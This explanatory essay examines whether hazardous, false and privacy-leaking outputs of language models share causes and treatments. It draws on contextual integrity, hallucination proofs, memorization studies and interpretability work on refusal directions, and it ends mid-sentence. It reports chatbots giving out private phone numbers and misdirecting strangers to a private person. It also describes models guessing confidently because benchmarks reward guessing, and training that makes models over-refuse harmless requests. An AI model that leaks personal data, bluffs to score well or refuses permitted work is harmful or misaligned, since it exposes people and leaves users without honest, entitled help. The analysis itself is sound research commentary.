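# Are hazardous, false and privacy-violating outputs of language models the same kind of defect?

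## The three faults and the four treatments

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on these models. The models sometimes give instructions that would help someone cause serious harm, state falsehoods as fact, or reveal personal information to people who have no right to it. Developers often group these faults together as bad outputs and use the same training methods against them. Whether this grouping is sound depends on what causes each fault, what would count as fixing it, and how a shared treatment affects answers that had nothing wrong with them.

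### One question form, several faults

The reply "The number is 555-0142" to the question "What is the phone number of X?" can be a good answer, a privacy leak or a falsehood. If X is the city library and the number is right, it is a good answer. If X is a private person whose number was in a mailing list that somebody put online by mistake, and the model memorized the list, meaning that it stored the list closely enough during training to reproduce it, the reply is correct but leaks private information. If X is someone the user made up, the number is invented and the reply is false. The wording is the same in all three cases, so telling them apart requires knowing whether X exists, where the digits came from and who is asking.

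Phone numbers rarely help anyone do great damage, so the set needs one more request, in which a user asks for working instructions for making a nerve agent. Here the danger comes from accuracy, so a reply that gets the chemistry wrong is false but usually less dangerous.

| Request | Reply | True? | What is wrong with it | Better reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of the city library | The library's number | Yes | Nothing | The same |
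| Number of a private person | The person's number, from memorized text | Yes | The asker has no claim to it | Decline to share it |
| Number of an invented person | Made-up digits | No | It presents a guess as fact | "I have no record of this person" |
| How to make a nerve agent | Working instructions | Yes | It would help someone cause serious harm | Decline to help |

The last three rows define the faults. A *hazardous output* would help someone cause serious harm, usually because it is correct. A *false output*, or hallucination, is a plausible but untrue statement made without adequate warning that it may be wrong. A *privacy-violating output* passes on information about a person in a way that breaks the norms under which it was shared, whether or not the model had memorized it.

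For *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, the journalist Matt Novak (2026) asked five chatbots for his own phone number. ChatGPT gave a real number that he had used for many years but had since given up. It had apparently searched for the number and found it in a PDF of a freedom-of-information request he sent to the US Federal Trade Commission in 2016. When he asked for another number in California, it gave that of a different Matt Novak. Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini all declined to give his phone number, although Perplexity gave his username on the messaging app Signal. Gemini also correctly named him as the owner of a number he typed in, but he hands that number out freely and did not mind.

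One reply can have two faults. In *El extraño caso del hombre*, Pérez Colomé (2026) describes Fernando, a Spanish engineer who in August 2026 received an angry message from a customer of an online pharmacy, with a screenshot in which Google's Gemini Flash gave his number as the pharmacy's WhatsApp contact. By October at least eight people had written or called, including someone who wanted a used mountain bike and a Russian cook looking for work, whom ChatGPT had referred to him. One woman, whose message showed her name and photograph, asked him about a treatment for menopause symptoms, so a false answer about a business had also led her to disclose medical details to a stranger. Fernando came to find it very odd that a model would simply hallucinate his number. If the number came from some text about him, the replies were leaks as well as falsehoods. If the model produced it by chance, the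 replies leaked no information about him, though they still led strangers to contact him.

### Doubt and calibration

The definition of a false output includes a condition about doubt because a model cannot always avoid being wrong, but sounding certain when wrong is a further failing. The literature uses *hallucination* loosely, both for statements that contradict the outside world and for replies that contradict the user's own prompt, such as a miscount of the letters in a word the user typed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) criticizes the usual evaluations for checking only whether an answer is correct, which treats a confident error the same as a properly hedged one.

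*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a confident falsehood. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for the birthday of the lead author, Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different date in each of three attempts (3 July, 15 June and 1 January), and all three were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

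*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about phone numbers, gets 60 right, and gives every answer a confidence of 60 per cent. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is little help in deciding whether to dial a particular number, because right and wrong answers have the same score. The model lacks *discrimination*, the ability of a confidence signal to tell right answers from wrong ones case by case.

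A model can also discriminate perfectly but be poorly calibrated. Suppose it assigns 90 per cent confidence to each of the 60 right answers and 80 per cent to each of the 40 wrong ones. A threshold of 85 per cent separates the right answers from the wrong ones without error, but the average confidence is 86 per cent and only 60 per cent of the answers are right. A more realistic model might assign 90 per cent confidence to fifty answers, of which 45 are right, and 30 per cent to the other fifty, of which 15 are right. That model is calibrated and discriminates fairly well.

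*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points out that calibration is a property of a model's internal probabilities. Readers don't see those probabilities unless something turns them into words. ChatGPT's reply to Novak did include a note that it could not verify whether the number was still current. That note was an appropriate guard against falsehood, but it did nothing about the leak. Being 99 per cent confident that a private number is correct does not justify printing it, and a warning that the number may be out of date does not give the asker a right to it.

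### Privacy as appropriate flow

Among researchers who study privacy in language models, the most influential account of what gives an asker a right to information is *contextual integrity*, a theory by Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech. In an early statement of the theory, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) argued that protecting privacy means gathering and spreading information in ways that fit the norms of the setting it came from. Privacy in this sense does not require secrecy. Tenants tell landlords about their finances and taxpayers tell the state what they earn without giving up any privacy, because these disclosures are expected in those settings. A friend who spreads the details of someone's troubled marriage breaks a norm even if the details are true.

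*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) lists five values that must be specified to judge a flow of information: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and under what condition it passes (the "transmission principle", for instance with consent, or in confidence). For Novak's old number, the subject and the type of information stayed the same between 2016 and 2026, but the other three values changed. In 2016, Novak himself sent the number to a federal agency, presumably on the condition that the agency would use it to deal with his request. In 2026, a chatbot sent it to anyone who typed the question, without any condition.

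The same comparison rebuts the defence that anyone may use information that is already public. Nissenbaum's example is court records, which were once kept on paper in courthouses. Putting them online greatly changed the flow of information, even though the content stayed the same. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) makes this point against companies, including OpenAI, that have defended their data collection by calling the data "publicly available". It argues that the phrase describes the type of information but does not specify the other values.

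The theory is hard to apply because somebody has to know the norms, and norms change. Novak recalls that American cities once delivered a book of nearly everyone's phone number and address to every home, and nobody thought it strange. People also disagree about norms. *Say Something Else* (2026) notes that a detail fit for a close friend may be risky to tell a manager and unnecessary in a housing matter, and that people's judgments of what violates privacy vary with their experiences. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* concedes that some flows have no settled norm, so whether they violate privacy has no determinate answer. Laws do not solve the problem, because *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) observes that they do not always match the norms people live by.

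A chatbot has the added difficulty that it often cannot tell who is asking. Novak was asking for his own number, and only Grok's reply acknowledged this. Models also make mistakes when the roles are clear. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) staged conversations between two language models, one holding private information and the other seeking it. The holders shared it both with rightful recipients who needed it and with people who were not entitled to it.

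### How training works, and four ways to change the result

In *pretraining*, the first stage, developers split a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the model assign a probability to every possible next token. They then adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. It is about 4.6 if the probability was 1 per cent and about 0.7 if it was 50 per cent. The result is a base model, which approximates the patterns in text of all kinds. The library's number, the leaked mailing list and a chemistry manual all enter the model through this same procedure, and the penalty has no separate term for whether a sentence is true, dangerous or private.

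Everything after that, except outside tools, counts as post-training. In *refusal training*, developers write or generate examples in which a request is politely declined, then adjust the weights to make such refusals more probable after similar requests. A refusal can be a *safety refusal* ("I must not"), which suits the nerve agent case, or a *knowledge refusal* ("I do not know"), which suits the invented person case. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) sorts the refusals in training data into sixteen categories and draws nearly the same distinction in its title. Declining to give the library's number is an *over-refusal*.

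In *preference tuning*, a reviewer, who may be a person or another model, compares two replies to the same request and marks the better one. In the classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a scoring model to these choices so that the gap between two scores predicts which reply would win. In the usual formula, a reply that scores one point higher is predicted to win about 73 per cent of the time. Developers then adjust the language model towards replies that score higher. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the scoring model and adjusts the language model directly from the pairs. Both methods use only the reviewer's choice between replies, so a preference for refusing over disclosing a private number is recorded in the same way as a preference for a right number over a wrong one.

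*Unlearning* changes a trained model so that it no longer shows some chosen knowledge or behavior. If a private person asks for her number to be deleted, the developer could drop the pages that contain it and train a new model from scratch, but that costs far too much to do on request. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a shortcut. The developer divides the training data into an unlearn set and a retain set, then alters the finished model until it behaves as nearly as possible like one trained only on the retain set. The simplest technique, gradient ascent, is pretraining with the sign reversed, so each step makes the chosen text less probable. Other techniques train the model on harmless substitute replies, or leave the weights alone and adjust its inputs or outputs. Unlearning can therefore mean either *removal*, which ends the influence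 of particular training data on the weights, or *suppression*, which stops content from appearing in outputs whether or not the weights still hold it.

*Retrieval* lets the model consult documents when it answers, without changing its weights. The system turns the question into a search, fetches passages, and adds them to the model's input along with the question. If a library changed its phone number last week, the model can still give the correct one, provided the library's website is up to date. Retrieval can also lead the model to give out a journalist's phone number from a ten-year-old PDF.

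### Three tests for "same kind"

Calling these faults the same kind of defect could mean several things, and much of the disagreement comes from people meaning different things by it. It helps to ask whether the faults are the same in each sense separately.

The *cause test* asks whether the faults arise in the same way. A leaked number and a working recipe may both come from accurate recall of training text, but made-up digits can't come from recall, at least not in the same sense, because the training text contained nothing about the invented person.

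The *repair test* is whether one standard of success would fit all three faults once they are repaired. A repaired false output is either true or openly uncertain, and the model can still discuss the subject. That standard doesn't work for the nerve agent, because a more accurate answer is more harmful. For the private number, success depends on who receives it. A clinic's booking assistant may read a patient's number to the nurse who has to call her, but should not read it to an unknown caller.

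The *treatment test* is whether a single treatment can reduce all the faults without doing damage. Damage includes making one of the other faults worse and *overreach*, which is blocking or spoiling content that had no fault. A model that refuses every question containing the words "phone number" will not leak or invent numbers, but it fails the test because it also refuses to give the library's number. Almost any further training does some damage, so the damage from a single treatment should be compared with the damage from treating each fault separately.

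Faults can pass one of these tests and fail another. A single treatment can work on faults with unrelated causes, as when an output filter catches text regardless of where it came from. Faults that share a cause can also need different repairs. The model may be recalling both the library's number and the private number exactly, but only the private number needs a repair.

### Two starting positions

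Some researchers treat every fault as unwanted text whose probability should fall, and there are good arguments for doing so. A language model is, mathematically, a probability distribution over text, and training can only move probability from some strings to others. In their formal analysis, Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible strings into valid ones and errors, allow the errors to be any subset, and treat hallucinations as a special case. Practitioners often group the faults together too. BeaverTails, a dataset of 330,000 labelled question-and-answer pairs described by von Recum and colleagues, includes privacy violation, weapons and some kinds of misinformation among its fourteen categories of harm. Qiu and colleagues present unlearning as a tool for privacy, copyright and safety, and Yao and colleagues applied a single unlearning method to harmful answers, copyrighted text and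 hallucinations. A developer also has only one set of weights to ship, and separate treatments can interfere with each other.

Contextual integrity does not refute this view either. The probabilities are conditional on everything in the prompt, so the same digits can be likely in a reply to the nurse and unlikely in a reply to the stranger. The defender can express any distinction a critic can state as a difference in conditional probability.

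The rival view holds that truth, danger and entitlement are separate properties of a statement, and that a treatment has to take account of the difference. The properties vary independently and depend on different facts. Whether a number is correct depends on the telephone network; whether a recipe is dangerous depends on what a reader could do with it; whether someone may have the number depends on who that person is and how the number came to be on record. An early and widely used description of what an AI assistant should be, "helpful, honest, and harmless", lists honesty and harmlessness separately. Fixing one property can also make another worse. ChatGPT's number for Novak was out of date, and correcting it would have meant giving a stranger his current one.

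Holders of this view can accept that training only moves probability. They object that labelling an output "unwanted" does not specify which outputs should become more probable. This hardly matters for a leak, because most other replies will do once the private number has become very improbable. It matters a great deal for a false birthday, because lowering the probability of the wrong date the model produced leaves 363 other wrong dates. The developer has to raise the probability of either the true date or "I don't know", and choosing between them requires finding out whether the model has the answer. Qiu and colleagues draw a related distinction between unlearning and model editing, the direct correction of single facts in a model's weights. Editing starts from a definite target, whereas unlearning can remove something without replacing it. A defender of the unwanted-text view can correctly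 reply that lowering the probability of all 365 dates, for people about whom the model has no information, amounts to teaching it to say "I don't know". But this requires a signal that separates those people from the ones whose birthdays the model has right, and a list of forbidden strings does not contain one.

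## What definitions and proofs say about their causes

A model can invent a birthday even when every birthday in its training text is correct. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), an early catalogue of language model risks, gives the example of a model trained on the sentences "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat". The model may give some probability to "Leila owns a cat", which fits the pattern but may well be false. Kalai and colleagues proved a lower limit on how often errors of this sort occur.

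### Errors from error-free data

The theorem connects writing valid statements with recognizing them, which seems easier. The recognition test uses a large set of statements, half of them valid because they come from the same source as the training text and half of them random errors. Any language model can be used to classify these statements, because it assigns a probability to each one. A statement counts as valid if its probability is higher than 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors, and as an error otherwise.

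A model that does badly on this test must also write errors of its own. One way to do badly is to put an error above the threshold. The model then writes that error with a probability of more than 1/E, which is over twice the error's weight in the test. The other way is to leave valid statements below the threshold. A model that fits its training text puts about as much total probability below the threshold as the text does. If there are V valid statements, the ones below the threshold can hold at most V/E of that probability between them, so the rest has to fall on errors. Together these give:

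error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

Here δ is the gap between the model and the training text in how much probability each puts above the threshold.

If a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, the model has no basis for favouring any date and gives each one a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so every date is classified as an error. Only the true date is misclassified, but it has half the weight in the test, so the misclassification rate is 50 per cent. There are two valid replies, the true date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so V/E is 2/364, and δ is zero. The theorem therefore puts the error rate at 99.5 per cent or more. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7 per cent.

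The proof depends on δ being small. After pretraining it usually is, because a model with a large δ could reduce its training penalty by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. Kalai and colleagues treat δ as a measure of calibration, but it compares the model with its training text rather than comparing the model's stated confidence with its accuracy. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors but has a very large δ, because most text does not consist of "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues accept that a well-behaved chatbot should therefore be badly calibrated in their sense. Imitating text closely leads to errors, and later training can avoid them by making the model imitate text less closely.

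Other researchers have concluded that hallucination is inevitable for every model. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) list all possible models and all possible inputs, pair each model with an input, and define the correct answer to that input as something other than the model's answer, so every model is wrong at least once. Under this definition, even "I don't know" counts as a hallucination. Their proof from the halting problem (whether a given program will ever stop, which no algorithm can decide in every case) allows only yes or no as an answer. These proofs show that no model can answer everything correctly, but not that a model must state falsehoods without warning. Kalai and colleagues reject that conclusion because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

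### Facts that appear once

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the journal version of the argument by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, shows that a pretrained model's error rate on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, should be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Country capitals all appear many times, so the minimum error rate for them is zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

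The reasoning goes back to an estimator Alan Turing devised. Someone who has read thousands of obituaries, a fifth of them about people mentioned nowhere else, should expect about a fifth of the next batch to be about people they have never read about. A model asked about those people can only guess or abstain. The full theorem subtracts corrections from the 20 per cent. With a billion training examples, the corrections come to about one percentage point, which leaves a limit of about 19 per cent. With a million, they come to about twelve points, which leaves a limit of less than 8 per cent.

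The theorem uses the number of facts that appear only once in the training data to estimate how many are missing altogether. It does not prove that models invent the birthdays that appear once. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a learner that comes close to the limit, yet memorizes every birthday after a single exposure and guesses only the missing ones. What real models do with a birthday that appears once is an empirical question that depends on how well they memorize.

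### How grading rewards guessing

Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage that answer. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what PGGB stands for. All three gave wrong answers (a statistical method, an investment fund and a group-buying scheme) instead of "I don't know".

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". If a model's answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right, guessing scores 0.6 points on average and abstaining scores zero. Even a random guess at a birthday has a positive expected score, so abstaining is never the best choice. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave little.

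Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (misprinted as 2 in the preprint). A guess with a 60 per cent chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so abstaining is better. At exactly 75 per cent confidence, answering and abstaining both have an expected score of zero. Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in school examinations, but Kalai and colleagues add that the model should be told the penalty before it answers.

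They tested the effect of grading on four leading models of late 2025, using 4,326 factual questions and a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. For GPT-5, the safeguard lowered accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42 but raised the score with a one-point penalty for wrong answers from 0.05 to 0.28. Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern. A developer who chose between versions by accuracy alone would have rejected the safeguard. When the questions stated penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

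This is good evidence about why falsehoods persist, but it does not extend to hazardous or privacy-violating outputs. A private person's correct phone number earns one point under both plain grading and the penalty rule, as do correct instructions for making a nerve agent. A developer could train a model to score perfectly at every threshold without reducing either fault.

### Repetition and recitation

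A model can leak a number from a mailing list only if it has stored it, and storage depends heavily on repetition. *FictionalQA* (2025) describes this as the most widely corroborated result in research on memorization. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) grouped training strings by how many copies the training text contained, from 2 to 900, and found that the fraction of each group that could be extracted from the model rose by a roughly equal amount each time the number of copies doubled. The report on *AlexaTM 20B* (2022), a model from Amazon, found that the model had memorized about 2 per cent of the sequences that appeared twice and about 16 per cent of those that appeared fifty times. Larger models memorize more and need fewer repetitions, so these percentages are probably too low for current models.

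These figures suggest that the same kind of fact, such as a birthday, can lead to a falsehood or a privacy leak depending on how often it appeared in the training text. If a birthday appeared in a single obituary, the model has probably not retained it and tends to invent a date, much as it would if the birthday had never appeared. If it appeared on fifty people-search pages, the model is much more likely to recite it, which is a leak if the asker has no claim to it.

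One weakness in this inference is that the memorization studies count exact strings, but a model may know a fact without being able to reproduce any sentence that contained it. Two other findings partly address this. *FictionalQA* cites work in which models did better on knowledge-heavy tests when the people and things involved appeared more often in training. Kalai and colleagues report that follow-up experiments largely corroborate the link between hallucination and facts that appear only once in training.

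There are exceptions in both directions. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) notes that models also memorize rare and unique sequences, and that GPT-2, an early model, could reproduce people's contact details word for word. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) tracked a 12-billion-parameter model through training and found that heavily duplicated text made up a shrinking share of what it had memorized, so repetition cannot be the whole explanation. *Memory Dial* (2026), which trained models with an adjustable pressure to memorize, found that frequent sequences needed less pressure than rare ones. However, it ranked sequences by how common their tokens were, and common wording is easier to predict anyway. In the other direction, models have been notorious for inventing references to books and articles, although most publications are mentioned in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that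 a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

The theorem does not account for all three faults, although a supporter of the unwanted-text view might claim that it does because its errors can be any set of strings. It assumes that the training text contains no errors, but private numbers and weapon recipes usually get into a model because the training text contains them. If the text has no falsehoods, a model that fits it perfectly will state none, but it will still print private numbers as often as the text does. A better fit to the data therefore reduces false statements but does not stop a model from repeating private or hazardous text.

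Some falsehoods enter a model the same way private data does, through its training text. Web text contains conspiracy theories and popular misconceptions, and if one appears there many times, the model may repeat it just as it would repeat a phone number.

### Personal traits that nobody wrote down

A model can also violate someone's privacy without having stored anything about them. For example, a user might describe their neighbourhood, diet and weekend plans, and the model might infer their religion from patterns it learned from other people's writing. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* lists gender, race, sexual orientation, income and religion as traits a model might infer. The paper holds that inferred and leaked traits "differ entirely in their root cause", though they may feel the same to the person concerned. Technical limits on how much a model retains about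 any individual can reduce leaks, but they may not prevent inferences, which rely on correlations among other people. The paper suggests preventing a model from making certain types of inference instead.

Inferring a person's religion is mechanically closer to inventing a birthday than to reciting a phone number, because the model fills a gap with whatever the pattern makes likely instead of repeating memorized text. Guesses about religion can be right far more often than chance because religion is correlated with other things people write about, while a birthday is correlated with almost nothing. Hazardous outputs can also come from either memorization or inference, since a model can copy instructions from a manual or combine scattered public facts into something dangerous.

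| Fault | By repeating stored text | By filling a gap from patterns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False output | A popular misconception | An invented birthday |
| Privacy-violating output | A number from a leaked mailing list | A religion inferred from someone's messages |
| Hazardous output | Instructions copied from a manual | A security flaw worked out from many public documents |

On the cause test, two mechanisms contribute to all three faults, so the faults have neither a single shared cause nor a separate cause each. A treatment that only removes stored text would address the entries in the middle column but have little effect on those in the right-hand column, whichever fault the developer meant to fix.

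### When being right is the problem

The faults differ more sharply in how their harm depends on accuracy. In *Information Hazards*, Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. His examples include the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. He also counts embarrassing facts about a person, and notes that people may find their privacy infringed simply because others know things about them. He sets aside harm from false information, such as a report that a carcinogenic drug is safe.

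*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* adopted this definition. It places leaked and correctly inferred personal data under information hazards, and falsehoods under misinformation harms. The scheme therefore separates harms that come from truth from harms that come from error, but it doesn't match the three faults exactly, because many requests for weapon instructions would belong in a further class for malicious uses. *The AI risk repository* (2024), which combined many classifications of AI risk, started from a later version of this scheme.

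No single confidence threshold can limit the harm from both hazardous and false answers, because a hazardous answer does harm when it is correct and an ordinary factual answer does harm when it is wrong. Suppose an answer has probability *p* of being correct. The expected harm is *p* × *H* for a hazardous answer that does harm *H* when correct, and (1 − *p*) × *M* for an ordinary answer that does harm *M* when wrong. If, for illustration, *H* and *M* are both 100, then at 90 per cent confidence the hazardous answer has an expected harm of 90 and the ordinary one 10. At 10 per cent confidence the figures are reversed. A rule that lets the model answer only when it is more than 75 per cent sure will therefore block a doubtful birthday but allow a weapon recipe that is likely to work. Reversing the rule would block that recipe, but it would also block the birthdays most likely to be correct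 and allow the doubtful ones.

A defender of shared treatment can reasonably reply that one formula can cover both cases if it includes the value of a correct answer, *R*. Answering is better than declining when *p* × *R* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *M*. For the library's phone number *R* is positive, and if *R* is 1 and *M* is 3, the model should answer when it is more than 75 per cent sure, as under the grading rule. For the nerve agent *R* is hugely negative, so no level of confidence justifies an answer. For a patient's number *R* is positive when the nurse asks and negative when a stranger does. This rule is sensible, but it needs two separate inputs, because better knowledge of *p* gives no information about *R*. Training a model only to judge its own accuracy therefore supplies *p* but not *R*.

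The illustration is too simple, partly because wrong instructions for a dangerous procedure can injure the person who follows them. If that injury has harm *W*, the expected harm of the hazardous answer becomes *p* × *H* + (1 − *p*) × *W*. This still rises with accuracy as long as *H* is larger than *W*, as it is for a weapon that could kill hundreds of people. For a question about a safe dose of medicine, a correct answer does almost no harm and a wrong one could be fatal, so accuracy makes the answer safer. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* accordingly puts wrong dosages under misinformation. The subject of a question is therefore a poor guide to whether accuracy makes the answer safer or more harmful. Two questions about the same toxic chemical can need opposite treatment if one person wants to avoid it and the other wants to use it.

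A partly wrong answer can also be hazardous. Bostrom points out that a general idea may be enough for a well-prepared developer, and that drawing attention to a promising method can raise the risk even when the method is already public. A trained chemist may still learn which approach to try from a recipe with the wrong quantities. For experts, then, the harm may rise steeply as accuracy first increases and level off well before the answer is fully correct.

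The harm from falsehoods does not always fall as accuracy rises, either. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* argues that a model that is right 99 per cent of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people come to rely on it. Suppose that 1 per cent of users act on the less accurate model's answers without checking, and 90 per cent do so with the more accurate one. Then 0.5 per cent of the first model's answers lead someone to act on a falsehood, compared with 0.9 per cent of the second's, so the more accurate model does more harm. A warning on doubtful answers would help if the model could identify them.

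A statement about a real person is the hardest case for a strict division between the faults. Suppose a chatbot tells an employer that a named job applicant has a serious mental illness. If the statement is true, it discloses medical information to someone who should not have it. If it is false, the applicant may lose the job anyway, and false claims about real people have led to complaints against developers. Let *p* be the probability that the statement is true, *L* the harm if it is true, and *D* the harm if it is false. The expected harm is *p* × *L* + (1 − *p*) × *D*, which hardly changes with *p* when *L* and *D* are about equal. Making the model more accurate would only replace defamation with disclosure, and a warning that the claim may be wrong would not stop the employer from wondering. Declining to answer prevents both harms and does not require checking whether the claim is true.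 This shared treatment works well here because it is clear from the request alone, from an employer about an applicant's health, that no answer is appropriate. The same refusal would be an over-refusal if the question were about a politician who had publicly announced her own illness.

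## Whether models separate "I must not" from "I do not know"

A model can avoid a hazardous output, a privacy leak or a falsehood by declining to answer, and refusals often sound alike even when the reasons for them differ. If the same internal process produces refusals for safety and refusals for lack of knowledge, training that strengthens one kind should also strengthen the other, which would favour treating the three defects together. In 2026 several groups of researchers looked for such a process inside models that were about to reply.

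### Directions and probes

A language model passes a prompt through a stack of layers, about thirty or forty in a small model. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called *activations*. Each list gives the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per number.

To find a *direction* for refusal in this space, researchers take some prompts that the model should decline and some that it should answer. They record the activations at the end of each prompt, just before the reply starts, then average each group and subtract:

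direction = average for declined prompts − average for answered prompts

With two dimensions instead of thousands, the declined prompts might average (5, 2) and the others (1, 2). Subtracting gives a direction of (4, 0), so the first number rises with refusal and the second is irrelevant. But the subtraction picks up every average difference between the groups, so if the declined prompts are also longer or about other topics, the direction will partly represent length or topic.

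*Cosine similarity* measures how closely two directions agree. It is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles, as unrelated directions in such a large space nearly always are. Its square is the share of one direction's squared length that lies along the other, which is 56 per cent for a similarity of 0.75 and 4 per cent for a similarity of 0.2.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that sorts prompts by the activations they produce in the model. It computes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. Training a probe on safety refusals and testing it on knowledge refusals shows whether the same weighted sum separates both from ordinary requests. High accuracy means the activations contain this information, but the model may not use it. To check, researchers add a direction to the activations while the model is writing, which is called *steering*, and see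 whether the replies change.

### Evidence for a shared way of declining

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, assembled 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In their example, the user asks how to find the phone number of a character in a novel, the Library of Congress, a named woman in the user's apartment building, or the building's management office. A model should say that it has no number for the character, decline to help find the woman's, and help with the other two. The knowledge direction is the average shift from prompts like the library one to prompts like the character one. The safety direction is the average shift from prompts like the office one to prompts like the one about the woman.

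They tested three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2) and a version of each with extra refusal training. The two directions were most similar between a quarter and halfway through the layers, where their cosine similarity ranged from 0.70 to 0.79 across the six models. In two newer models, it was 0.78 (Qwen3.5-9B) and 0.72 (Gemma-3-12B).

The probes trained on safety prompts sorted 80 to 86 per cent of the knowledge prompts correctly, but those trained on knowledge prompts sorted only 58 to 63 per cent of the safety prompts correctly, when guessing would give 50. Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals rely more on the shared part. The knowledge prompts may also be easier to sort, since probes trained and tested on them reached about 95 per cent. An invented name is probably a strong cue, and a probe that relies on invented names is little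 use for a question about a real neighbour.

In the account that Son and colleagues call "commit-then-specify", a shared component first commits the model to declining, and the last layers then specify the reason. As evidence, they worked out which words the final-layer directions make more likely. The shared part makes "sorry" and "regret" more likely relative to "yes" and "sure". The difference between the directions separates knowledge-related words such as "presently" from safety-related words such as "legal", "illegal" and "privacy". Adding either full direction generally made the models decline more of the harmless prompts, strongly in Llama and weakly in Gemma. In one example, adding only the part specific to one kind of refusal changed the reason given in the reply.

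The account explains the wording of a refusal more convincingly than the decision to refuse. The gap in probe transfer already appeared in the early layers, so the activations must differ by type of refusal well before the last layers. The model may therefore encode the reason for a refusal before the decision to refuse.

The shared direction may also contain something besides refusal. The instructions for writing the answerable prompts listed public institutions among the preferred subjects for both kinds. In the phone example, both declined prompts are about individuals and both answerable ones are about offices, so part of the overlap could reflect the difference between people and institutions. Son and colleagues checked that shared templates could not explain why the declined prompts resembled each other, but this does not rule out a difference common to both subtractions.

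### The order of training

To get models that made both kinds of refusal, Son and colleagues trained them on knowledge refusals and safety refusals in different orders. The results for Llama, in per cent, were:

| Extra training | General knowledge test | School mathematics test | Harmless requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.9 | 65.5 | 26.4 |
| Knowledge only | 65.5 | 42.3 | 59.6 |
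| Safety only | 57.4 | 50.3 | 12.4 |
| Knowledge, then safety | 61.8 | 66.6 | 15.2 |
| Safety, then knowledge | 46.6 | 35.3 | 74.8 |
| Both mixed together | 55.4 | 52.3 | 16.0 |

Safety training followed by knowledge training greatly reduced Llama's general ability and made it refuse three-quarters of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The reverse order preserved its general ability and reduced over-refusal. Qwen and Gemma also did better with knowledge training first, though they lost less than Llama did from the other order.

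Training three models only to say "I don't know" made two of them refuse more harmless requests, even though lack of knowledge was not the problem with those requests. These refusals more than doubled in Llama and rose less in Qwen, but fell in Gemma.

Son and colleagues suggest that safety training followed by knowledge training suppresses answers in general. A simpler explanation is that the last stage of training has the strongest effect. Their safety training method was designed to reduce unnecessary refusals as well as teach necessary ones, so if it came last, it could correct the unnecessary refusals caused by knowledge training. With a safety method that only taught models to refuse, the better order might be different.

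The internal measurements would not have predicted these results. One version of Llama refused five times as many harmless requests as the other, but the gap between the two directions of probe transfer was similar, at 22 percentage points after the good order and 24 after the bad one.

### Studies that find little overlap

Other researchers have found the two kinds of refusal to be nearly unrelated. Aaliyan, in *Two Refusals or One?*, compared the directions for the two refusals at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and ran smaller checks on two other models. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, added ambiguous questions as a third category. The prompts in each of their pairs differ in a single slot. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous because more than one film has that title, and adding "2006" makes it clear. For unknown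 facts they replaced a real novel with an invented one, and for harmful requests, the harmful action with a harmless one.

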